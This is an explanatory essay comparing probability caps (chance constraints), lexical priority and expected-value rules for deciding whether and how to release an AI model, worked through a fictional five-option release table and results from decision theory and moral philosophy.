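# Capping the Probability of an AI Catastrophe: Chance Constraints, Lexical Priority and Expected Value

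## The decision and three rules for making it

A cap on catastrophe probability is a rule for decisions in which the more beneficial options also carry a higher chance of catastrophe. The decision-maker sets the highest probability of catastrophe they will permit, rules out every option above it, and takes the most beneficial option left. Operations researchers call this limit a chance constraint. There are two main alternatives. Under an expected value rule, the decision-maker treats the catastrophe as a finite loss and weighs it against benefits like any other loss. Under lexical priority, the decision-maker takes the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, however beneficial the others are, and considers benefits only to break ties.

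AI developers now face decisions of this kind. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that much of the risk from the most capable AI systems could stem from a small number of "go/no-go" decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A company making such a decision necessarily accepts some risk. In their example, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody malicious acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions.

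The decision usually has more than two options. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe debates over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some people see a middle course, in which the companies keep their best models internal and give outsiders access through products for particular fields such as science and mathematics. Holding models back also has drawbacks. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

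### Catastrophe, probability and benefit

All three rules treat a catastrophe as any outcome past a stated severity line. OpenAI's line for "severe harm" is the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this criterion vague and noted that OpenAI gives no numerical probability for any specific risk. Everything past the line counts as the same kind of event, whether an accident kills 5,000 people or 50 million. This is a crude simplification, and it makes the placing of the line an important decision in its own right.

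A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Over a year of continuous flight (8,760 hours), the same hourly risk comes to about 1 in 114,000. Both figures describe an equally safe aircraft, but without the periods, a reader would think one aircraft was thousands of times safer than the other.

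Each option also has its own probability of catastrophe, so there is no single figure for "AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the odds of disaster depend on how developers train, test and safeguard their systems, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He adds that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero". In practice the probability is someone's estimate, which may be based on historical data, models or expert judgment. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates still highly unreliable for AI.

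Benefit, written B, is everything good that the decision-maker expects from an option over the same period, minus its ordinary costs. It might include medical research, saved labour and revenue. These are hard to measure on one scale, but all three rules need some ranking of benefits, and the expected value rule needs quantities.

### One release, five options

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and must decide how to release it for the coming year. All the figures are fictional.

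| Option | What the developer does | Benefit (B) | Catastrophe probability over one year (p) | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Keeps the model inside the company | 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Restricted | Gives access to vetted customers only | 60 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 50,000 |
| Monitored | Opens access to the public, with filters and close monitoring of use | 95 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1 in 16,700 |
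| Standard | Opens access to the public, with filters and routine checks | 100 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1 in 10,100 |
| Unfiltered | Opens access to the public without filters | 130 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 2,500 |

Withholding the model still carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, because somebody could steal it or it could do damage from inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills more generally that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

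Benefit and catastrophe probability both rise down the table, but unevenly. Moving from restricted to monitored release adds 35 units of benefit and 4 × 10⁻⁵ of catastrophe probability. Moving from monitored to standard release adds almost as much probability (3.9 × 10⁻⁵) but only 5 units of benefit. Much of the difference between the rules lies in how they treat that last step.

### What each rule chooses

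The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, builds on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility", where utility is a number representing how desirable an outcome is.

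A case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, illustrates the idea. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will partly cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If a full cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0 (half of 100 plus half of −100), and drug A has 90. She should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two would turn out better. The same reasoning applies to the AI release. The most likely result of every option in the table is no catastrophe, so a developer who planned only for the most likely result would always release unfiltered.

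For the release, the expected value rule needs one further number, the loss figure L, which is the size of the catastrophe in units of benefit. The rule is then:

**Choose the option with the greatest B − p × L.**

The answer depends heavily on L.

| Option | L = 10,000 | L = 200,000 | L = 1,000,000 | L = 4,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | −0.01 | −0.2 | −1 | **−4** |
| Restricted | 59.8 | 56 | **40** | −20 |
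| Monitored | 94.4 | **83** | 35 | −145 |
| Standard | 99.01 | 80.2 | 1 | −296 |
| Unfiltered | **126** | 50 | −270 | −1,470 |

The developer chooses unfiltered release at a loss figure L of 10,000, monitored release at 200,000 and restricted release at 1,000,000. Restricted release brings 60 units more than withholding but adds 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ of catastrophe probability, so withholding becomes the better choice once 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ × L exceeds 60, at an L of about 3.2 million.

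If one unit of benefit is worth $10 million, a loss figure of 10,000 means $100 billion and one of 1,000,000 means $10 trillion. A catastrophe of a few hundred billion dollars, only just past OpenAI's line, would therefore favour unfiltered release, whereas a much larger one would favour restriction or withholding. Since the expected value rule uses a single L for everything past the line, L has to be an average over catastrophes of very different sizes, and the worst may account for most of that average. Critics of the rule can fairly object that the whole decision depends on a number nobody knows well. Its defenders can reply that a rule without an explicit L still trades benefit against catastrophe, without stating the rate of exchange.

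Lexical priority does away with the price. The name comes from dictionaries, where the first letter settles the order of two words unless they share it. For any two options x and y:

**Rank x above y if p(x) < p(y), or if p(x) = p(y) and B(x) > B(y).**

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates the ordering with an agent that moves through a small grid of states, some of them dangerous to leave. From one starting point, the agent goes left because that path is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both paths are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the larger reward.

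In the release example, no two options tie on catastrophe probability, so under lexical priority their benefits don't affect the choice. The developer withholds, and would still withhold if restricted release had a benefit of a billion units or if its catastrophe probability fell to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Critics usually object to the rule for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls a closely related approach to absolute moral constraints "implausibly fanatical", because it requires people to minimize the probability of a violation whatever else they must give up. Lexical priority also conflicts with the continuity axiom of utility theory, which implies that a small enough chance of the worst outcome can be worth accepting for something better.

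The cap, written α, takes a different route:

**Choose the option with the greatest B among those with p ≤ α.**

Setting α at 1 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 over the year, rules out unfiltered release. Standard release has the most benefit of the four remaining options, so the developer chooses it. The calculation uses no loss figure or trade-off rate.

Moral philosophers discuss a similar rule for individuals, which permits an act only if its probability of, say, killing an innocent person is below 0.1%. Hardly anybody thinks it wrong to drive a friend to the airport just because the drive carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, so a ban on all risk would be too strict. But many people also feel that some risks are too high whatever the reward, which makes a threshold appealing.

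Developers' own policies sometimes have a similar structure but state the limit in words. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, sorts its models into three tiers by comparing them with existing models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological risks, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company may publish the weights of a top-tier model (the numbers that make up the trained system) only if it has documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below its red lines.

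### Why the cap looks like a compromise

In the release example, the cap falls between the other two rules. It lets the developer release something, which lexical priority does not, and it rules out the most dangerous option whatever the size of L. People who find it distasteful to put a value on mass death may be reassured that no benefit can justify exceeding the cap. The cap also leaves developers room to act below it, which addresses the concern that lexical priority would paralyse them all.

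But under the cap, the developer behaves as if the catastrophe were infinitely bad when its probability is above α and as if it did not matter at all when its probability is below α. Unfiltered release stays forbidden even if its benefit rises from 130 to 13,000. Standard release beats monitored release because its benefit is 100 rather than 95, and its extra 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ of catastrophe probability is ignored. If the catastrophe's loss is set at 1,000,000, an expected value calculation would subtract 39 units for that extra probability, nearly eight times the 5 units the developer gains.

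No single loss figure L makes the expected value rule match the cap in every case. With the table as it stands, any L between roughly 100,000 and 128,000 leads to standard release, as the cap does. But suppose unfiltered release were worth 1,000 units. The cap would still forbid it and select standard release. The expected value rule would reject unfiltered release only if L were above about 2.5 million, and at that L it would reject standard release too. The cap therefore expresses a different attitude to catastrophe and needs its own justification.

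### Three tests for the rules

How much these differences matter depends on how the rules behave in conditions more realistic than those in the table. The rules differ most clearly when the probability of catastrophe is near the cap, when probabilities are ambiguous, and when exposure to the risk is repeated.

Near the cap, a tiny difference in an estimate can change the decision. If the probability for standard release were 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, a difference of two in a million, the developer would have to switch to monitored release, even though the expected value of standard release at L = 200,000 would fall only from 80.2 to 79.8. The cap also gives a developer whose probability of catastrophe is 6 × 10⁻⁵ no reason to keep it there if dropping some monitoring would slightly increase the benefit.

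Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself. Suppose one group of experts puts the probability of catastrophe under standard release at 7 × 10⁻⁵, another puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴, and there is no good way to choose between them. Standard release is then either within the cap or at twice the cap. Ambiguity also affects the expected value rule, since a set of probabilities yields a range of expected values. At L = 200,000, with the other estimates unchanged, standard release has an expected value of 86 on the lower probability and 60 on the higher. Monitored release has an expected value of 83, so the choice between them depends on which probability is used. Lexical priority selects withholding in both cases, but only because every estimate gives withholding the lowest probability of catastrophe. If experts disagreed about whether withholding is the safest option, the answer from lexical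 priority would be uncertain too.

A small risk becomes a large one if it is repeated often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that any big enough criminal justice system will almost certainly convict an innocent person at some point, however small the chance in each trial. If a hundred developers each chose standard release, and their risks were independent, each would comply with the cap, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year would be close to 1%. Even if all hundred withheld their models, the combined risk would be about 1 in 10,000, which is the cap for a single release.

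## Ranking catastrophe above every benefit

Lexical priority is stricter than most people would want a release policy to be, but it is coherent. It satisfies three of the four conditions that expected utility theory places on rational preferences. It violates the fourth, continuity, which requires a decision-maker to put catastrophe and benefit on a single scale. The case for lexical priority depends largely on whether there is good reason to accept continuity.

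### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions, or axioms, in the 1940s. They concern preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so every option in the release example is a lottery between a catastrophe and a year without one. In the version that Shakerinava and colleagues use, the axioms are:

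- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the decision-maker either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Independence: x is at least as good as y if and only if a coin toss between x and some third lottery is at least as good as the same toss between y and that third lottery, however biased the coin.
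- Continuity: if x is better than y, and y is better than z, then some mixture of x and z is exactly as good as y.

If a decision-maker's preferences satisfy all four conditions, each outcome can be given a single utility such that the decision-maker always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

Three outcomes show what continuity adds: a year with 100 units of benefit and no catastrophe, a year with 60 units and no catastrophe, and a catastrophe. Continuity requires some probability q at which the developer is indifferent between a sure 60 units and a gamble that brings catastrophe with probability q and 100 units otherwise. With a loss figure L of 200,000, q is 1 in 5,000, because the expected loss of 40 then cancels the 40 extra units. Under lexical priority there is no such q, because the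 developer prefers the gamble when q is zero, which makes it a sure 100 units, and prefers the sure 60 when q is anything above zero.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, note that theorists often present continuity as a merely technical condition, and they repeat a common counterexample. It seems at least reasonable for somebody living comfortably to refuse an extra dollar that comes with a chance of being tortured to death, however tiny the chance. Yet people accept the risk of driving a friend to the airport or, in an example from Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), of driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache. Both reactions are common, but only the first conflicts with continuity. Perhaps people round very small probabilities down to zero when they drive, and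 stop doing so when an example draws attention to the worst outcome. If so, the torture example is weak evidence against continuity.

### From one number to a list

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that even without the continuity axiom, expected utility can still represent preferences that satisfy the other three axioms, provided each outcome has a list of numbers instead of a single utility. To compare two lotteries, the decision-maker calculates the expected value of each entry and ranks the resulting lists in dictionary order. The lottery with the larger first entry ranks higher, and later entries only break ties.

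McCarthy and colleagues show that some preferences need an infinitely long list, because there can be infinitely many levels of importance, each infinitely more important than the next. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, the list never needs more entries than the number of outcomes minus one, so the three outcomes above need at most two. Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite list in every case, which is too strong in general but doesn't affect their own two-entry result.

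Peter Fishburn gave a simpler and more direct derivation in 1971, in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*. He worked with preference intervals, the gaps between a better lottery and a worse one. All but one of Hausner's axioms are enough to sort these gaps into classes, and the order of the classes accounts for the order of the entries in the list.

McCarthy and colleagues give a test for whether one gap in value is infinitely larger than another. Suppose x is better than y, and s is better than t. The gap between x and y is infinitely larger than the gap between s and t if, for every probability ε above zero, an ε chance of x (and otherwise t) is better than an ε chance of y (and otherwise s). Any chance of improving y to x, however small, then outweighs a near-certain chance of improving t to s.

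In the release example, let x be 60 units without a catastrophe, y a catastrophe, s 100 units and t 60 units. The first mixture is 60 units for sure, and the second is 100 units with an ε chance of catastrophe. Under lexical priority, the sure 60 ranks higher for every ε, so the gap between 60 units and catastrophe is infinitely larger than the gap between 60 units and 100. These two classes of gap require two entries. If L is 200,000 instead, the sure 60 ranks higher only when ε is above 1 in 5,000, and a single number is enough because all the gaps belong to one class.

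Keeping one number and making the catastrophe infinitely bad would be simpler, but this fails with ordinary infinity. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines that would each cure a fatal disease, but have a 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million chance, respectively, of killing the patient. If death counts as minus infinity, all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor may prescribe any of them. All five release options would tie in the same way.

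*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg 2009) solves this problem with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite quantities that obey the usual arithmetic, so half of an infinite hyperreal is smaller than the whole. Herzberg's theorem concerns infinitely good outcomes, such as salvation in Pascal's wager, but it also works for infinitely bad ones if the ranking is reversed. For an infinite hyperreal I, the developer would choose the option with the greatest B − p × I. Withholding beats restricted release by 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ × I − 60, which is still infinite. Dividing every score by I gives −p + B/I, which makes benefits infinitesimal and catastrophe finite without changing the ranking.

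Mathematicians call scales of this kind non-Archimedean. One can write them as lists, infinite numbers or infinitesimals, whichever is most convenient. The formula with I is perhaps the most revealing, because it has the same form as the expected value rule and so shows that lexical priority is that rule with an infinite loss figure.

### Safety First

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the list has and what they mean. Shakerinava and colleagues settle both questions for the case of a single, infinitely bad outcome. Their main assumption is an axiom they call Safety First:

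**For any two lotteries x and y with no chance of catastrophe, and any ε above zero, a lottery that brings catastrophe with probability ε and otherwise x is worse than y.**

If the ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, and continuity for lotteries with no chance of catastrophe, then two entries are enough to score each outcome. A safe outcome with utility u scores (0, u), and a catastrophe scores (−1, 0).

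The expected value of the first entry is then minus the probability of catastrophe. The second entry is the expected benefit, and a catastrophe adds nothing to it. If the benefits in the release table arrive only when there is no catastrophe, withholding scores (−1 × 10⁻⁶, 0), restricted release scores (−2 × 10⁻⁵, 59.9988) and unfiltered release scores (−4 × 10⁻⁴, 129.948). The developer withholds because that option has the largest first entry.

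The zero in the catastrophe's score is arbitrary. Adding any multiple of the first entry to the second leaves every ranking unchanged, so scoring catastrophe (−1, −1,000,000) would represent the same preferences. In this sense, lexical priority does not require a figure for the size of the loss.

The representation treats all catastrophes as equally bad, but lists can also distinguish between them. Smith gives one death a score of (−1, 0), two deaths (−2, 0) and so on. A developer who scored catastrophes by deaths would minimize expected deaths instead of the probability of catastrophe. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 5,000 deaths amounts to 0.5 expected deaths, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of 50 million deaths amounts to 50. The two-entry rule favours the second gamble because catastrophe is less likely, whereas minimizing expected deaths favours the first.

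*Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* also applies this approach to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change.

Shakerinava and colleagues also consider an agent that makes a series of decisions. They add an axiom under which past events do not affect preferences about the future, and they treat a catastrophe as the end of the process. The value of a benefit the agent has already collected is then multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe afterwards. If a company gains 60 units this year and faces a 1% chance of catastrophe in later years, the 60 units count as 59.4.

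In this setting, they prove that there is always a stationary, deterministic policy that is best from every starting point. A stationary policy depends only on the current situation, not on the date or the history, and a deterministic one never chooses at random. These properties are useful to anyone reviewing decisions, who could check each one from the facts at the time. Maximizing benefit under a constraint can lack these properties, because it violates independence as well as continuity.

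However, the argument has a gap, because the proof assumes that every entry gives later events less weight than earlier ones. The first entry in the Safety First representation gives a catastrophe in ten years the same weight as one tomorrow. To use the result as it stands, a developer would have to discount later catastrophes at least slightly, and the first entry would then no longer be a plain probability.

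### When benefit counts

The main drawback of lexical priority, as the release example showed, is that benefit matters only when options tie exactly on the probability of catastrophe. Ties are easy to arrange in an example such as the grid that Shakerinava and colleagues use, where every dangerous state carries the same 0.1 probability of harm. Estimates for real AI systems would almost never tie, so benefit would almost never affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only settings where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such settings may be uncommon in practice.

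The rule would also require the developer to do more than withhold the model. If deleting the model cut the probability of catastrophe from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁷, the developer would have to delete it. Until it did, any security spending that reduced the chance of theft, however slightly, would take priority over every other use of the company's money.

Benefits can also include lives. Suppose restricted release would save 1,000 people over the year through better medical research. Compared with withholding, it adds 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of catastrophe, which means about 0.1 expected deaths if the catastrophe kills 5,000 people and about 152,000 if it kills 8 billion. Judged by expected deaths, restricted release is much better than withholding in the first case and much worse in the second, but lexical priority favours withholding in both. Lexical priority is therefore easiest to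 defend if the severity line is close to human extinction, although the expected value rule would often favour withholding at that severity too.

### Three ways to treat a small chance

These difficulties are an instance of a general problem for moral theories that give some considerations infinite weight. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that such theories have three ways to deal with uncertainty, none of them satisfactory.

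A theory with zero risk tolerance forbids any act that has any chance of violating the overriding requirement. Huemer's example is the view that breaking a promise is always wrong. Any act might break a forgotten promise, so every act would be wrong. Safety First is a milder but still extremely demanding form of zero tolerance. It ranks options instead of banning them, so the developer always has a permitted option even though all five carry some risk.

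At the other extreme is a theory in which the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. A developer would be allowed to release a model with a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe if the benefits were large enough.

The remaining possibility is to set a threshold probability of harm above which no benefit can justify an act. A cap on the probability of catastrophe is a threshold of this kind. Huemer objects that, under such a threshold, a person may be permitted to take each of two risks but forbidden to take both. This becomes a serious problem when a cap covers many deployments.

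In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) present the problem through a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody is certain whether he is endangering them on purpose. If he is doing so by accident, he is innocent, and an absolutist moral theory forbids killing the innocent. If the theory also forbids any risk of killing an innocent person, a rescuer who is 99.9% sure that the skier is a murderer must let ten people die. If it forbids shooting only when the skier is certainly innocent, a rescuer who is 99.9% sure of his innocence may shoot him. A probability threshold between these extremes avoids both results, but somebody has to choose where to set it.

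Huemer points out that many absolutists would allow the killing of an innocent person who poses a deadly threat, so he relies more on criminal trials. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, and guilt is never certain, a court that accepted no risk of doing so could never convict anyone. Both examples involve uncertainty about what kind of act someone is performing, whereas the AI case involves uncertainty about consequences, but all three have the same structure because they give infinite weight to something with a small probability.

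Huemer considers several ways to avoid the problem. A theory could prohibit only intended harm, since people usually know their own intentions. This would be of little use against an AI catastrophe, which a developer might cause without intending harm. Or a theory could limit the risk to each individual and ignore the total. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million civilians. Under this limit he may not shoot the man, but he may destroy a city, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of dying. A limit on individual risk would be a poor guide to AI catastrophes too, because a small risk to each person is compatible with a disaster that kills millions.

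Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weight. If a violation that is certain to occur has a finite weight W, a violation with probability p has a weight of p × W. The expected value rule treats the loss figure the same way, so his argument counts against both lexical priority and the cap. It is more convincing against lexical priority, since a rule that in practice ignores all benefits is hard to defend as a way of weighing them.

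### Ignoring very small risks

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, replies that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance with better tools from decision theory. His doctoral thesis, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), extends the defence to most absolutist theories. Smith describes his approach as combining Hausner's lists with a threshold below which a decision-maker may ignore a risk. Lawyers and philosophers call such a risk de minimis, meaning too small to matter.

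In Smith's example, the drive to the pharmacy has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody. With a de minimis threshold of 1 in 5 million, the driver may ignore that risk and take the friend's headache into account. A certain death would still outweigh any number of headaches. For the AI release, a threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ would treat both withholding and restricted release as having zero risk. Restricted release would then rank higher because it offers 60 units of benefit and withholding offers none.

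The problem with ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is that the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Smith describes a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of them poisonous and the rest painkillers. The chance of handing a friend a poisonous pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But each poisonous pill has only a 1 in 10 million chance of being picked, so someone who counted them as ten separate outcomes could ignore them all. Counting each painkiller separately as well would put all 10 million outcomes below the threshold, leaving no basis for a decision.

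Grouping equally bad outcomes doesn't help. If the first poisonous pill would kill one person, the second two, the third three and so on, the outcomes would stay separate and the person could ignore every one, even though more lives would be at stake.

An AI developer could exploit the same loophole. If the policy ignored any scenario with a probability below 1 × 10⁻⁵, the developer could divide standard release's 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ probability of catastrophe into ten scenarios (an engineered virus, an attack on the power grid, a stolen model and so on) of 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ each, and ignore them all. Treating everything past the severity line as one event closes this loophole, which is a good reason to accept that crude simplification.

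To avoid this problem, Lee-Stronach proposed comparing each outcome with the most probable outcome of the same act and ignoring only those that are far less likely, so at least one outcome always remains. But Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones a person may ignore.

Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by a different measure, which he calls normic risk. An outcome has a low normic risk if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need special explanation. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal crash on a short trip, there must be some explanation, such as faulty brakes or a pedestrian who ran into the road. If somebody picks a pill at random and it is poisonous, no special explanation is needed. The driver may therefore ignore the risk of a crash, but the person picking a pill may not ignore the risk of poison, even if the two probabilities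 are the same.

Splitting an outcome into narrower ones does not reduce its normic risk. Smith describes somebody who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine facility and has an 80% chance of infection. The chance of infection in any particular second is tiny, but infection in that second would need no more explanation than infection at any other time. Formally, "X or Y" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, whereas the probabilities of separate outcomes add up.

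This makes the framework stable, but it would be difficult to apply to advanced AI. If a model with well-understood safeguards caused a catastrophe, investigators would presumably look for a specific failure, but a catastrophe might need no special explanation if the model's developers had never understood why it behaved safely, however low their estimate of its probability. The distinction is useful, but we have little experience from which to judge what is normal. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have also raised three objections to the framework, and Smith responds to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

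Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, instead defend absolute priorities within orthodox expected utility theory. As Smith explains it, they cap how much the lesser consideration can count in total. If one headache counts as −1, two as −1.5, three as −1.75 and so on, no number of headaches can be as bad as a death that counts as −2. Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently, since the hundredth person's headache counts for almost nothing.

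In the release example, a ceiling on benefits would give the developer an absolute limit on risk while preserving continuity. Suppose no benefit could be worth more than 1,000 units, and L is 1,000,000. Then no benefit could justify a certain catastrophe, and no option with a catastrophe probability above about 0.1% could be better than withholding. Below that level, benefit and risk would still trade off in the usual way. The limit would depend on the ceiling and L, both of which are debatable.

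### Ignoring small differences

Another repair is to ignore small differences in probability instead of small probabilities. The developer chooses the option with the lower probability of catastrophe, unless the difference is no larger than some slack, in which case it chooses the more beneficial option. This seems sensible when estimates are imprecise. With a slack of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the developer would choose restricted release over withholding, because their probabilities differ by only 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm from 2015 that also allows each objective an acceptable amount of slack.

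Applied to pairs of options, however, slack can make preferences run in a circle. Suppose the slack is 1 × 10⁻⁵ and there are three options:

| Option | Benefit | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| B | 50 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

A and B differ by 0.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the slack, so the developer prefers B for its greater benefit. B and C also differ by 0.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the developer prefers C to B. But A and C differ by 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than the slack, so the developer prefers A to C, and its preferences form a cycle.

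This violates transitivity and leaves the developer with no best option. If a committee compared the options two at a time, the result would depend on the order of the comparisons. Starting with A against B leads to C, starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B, so whoever set the agenda could get any option they wanted. A developer who paid a small fee for each switch to a preferred option could also go from A to B to C and back to A, with less money than before.

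Slack also violates independence. The developer prefers A to C, but suppose the choice takes effect only if a coin lands heads, and the model is withheld if it lands tails. The gap in catastrophe probability halves to 0.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the slack, so the developer now prefers the toss with C to the toss with A. Pure lexical priority avoids this problem because halving a difference never turns it into a tie.

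The developer could avoid the circle by measuring slack from the safest option available. A is the safest option in the table, so anything up to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ would qualify, and B would win. But if A became unavailable, B would be the safest option, anything up to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ would qualify, and C would win. The developer would take a greater risk because they had lost an option they were not going to choose.

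Fixed bands of probability avoid both problems. If the developer treated all probabilities from 1 × 10⁻⁵ up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ as equal, and all those from there up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ as equal but worse, then B would beat A, A would beat C, and removing A would change nothing. The drawback is that 1.99 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.01 × 10⁻⁵ fall in different bands, even though 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.99 × 10⁻⁵ share one. If there are only two bands, permitted and forbidden, the boundary between them is a cap.

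## Writing the cap as a constraint

A rule with two bands, permitted and forbidden, fits on one line. If x stands for an option, the developer should:

**Choose x to maximize E[B(x)] subject to P(catastrophe under x) ≤ α.**

E[B(x)] is the expected benefit, shown as B in the release table. Operations researchers often write the condition in reverse, requiring a good outcome with at least some high probability. A 99.99% constraint in their papers is the same as a cap of 1 in 10,000.

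### From investments to heating oil

The rule began as advice to investors. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that they minimize the probability of ending up below a disastrous level of wealth. This "safety first" principle is close to lexical priority and has a similar drawback, since under it an investor who is well above the disaster level can do no better than hold cash. Three years later Lester Telser proposed that investors maximize their expected return while keeping the probability of disaster below a limit.

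Operations researchers reached the same idea while working on heating oil. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule its production when demand depends on the weather, and Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out the general method. The client was Standard Oil of New Jersey, as Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*. They had first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but this meant assuming a "clairvoyant malevolence" that weather doesn't have. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some cold spells would have made that impossible, and the company had already run short several times. The researchers therefore needed a way to express a policy that would hold almost always. *Safety-First Rules under Chance-Constrained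 Linear Programming* later connected this work with the investors' principle, using inequalities that limit the probability of a bad outcome with few assumptions about its distribution.

An AI developer can use the same formula, but has no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate p, and cannot count on anyone to repair the damage if one happens. The oil company, by contrast, had long weather records, and when it ran short, others took extraordinary measures to relieve the crisis.

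### What the constraint has to specify

Two developers could both adopt a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and end up with very different rules, depending on what they count.

The definition of the event needs to specify a causal link to the model as well as a severity threshold. Suppose attackers use a released model for one step of a biological attack that they would probably have managed without it. The rule could count every catastrophe in which the model plays a part, or only those that would not have happened without it. Investigators could more easily establish that the model played a part. The second option is closer to the harm the developer is responsible for, but it requires guessing what would have happened without the model.

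"Over one year" is also ambiguous. It can refer to catastrophes that happen during the year or to catastrophes that the year's decisions eventually cause. The difference is large for an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights. If publication carries a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁵ in each of the next ten years, it meets the annual cap on the first reading, but its total risk is about three times the cap on the second. The second reading is better for irreversible decisions.

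Whoever writes the cap must also decide whether it applies to total risk or to the risk that a decision adds. Standard release adds 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ to the risk of withholding the model. For a developer with poor security, the risk might be 5 × 10⁻⁵ even when the model is withheld. If release adds the same amount, the total is 1.48 × 10⁻⁴. A cap on total risk forbids this release, but a cap on added risk permits it, and so lets a careless developer add as much risk as a careful one.

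A cap on total risk has the opposite fault if it covers everybody's systems. If other companies' models carry a combined risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴ whatever this developer does, none of its five options can meet the cap, even those that add almost no risk. A workable compromise is to count all the risk from the developer's own systems and leave out everyone else's. The developer then gets no credit for a release that makes the world safer, for example by helping defenders repair vulnerable software, so the rule might need an exception for such releases.

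Charnes and colleagues distinguish individual chance constraints, which limit the probability of each hazard separately, from a joint constraint, which limits the probability that any of them occurs. Individual constraints again leave a loophole, because a catastrophe can be divided into scenarios small enough to pass. If the 4 × 10⁻⁴ for unfiltered release came from five hazards of 8 × 10⁻⁵ each, every one would meet an individual cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴.

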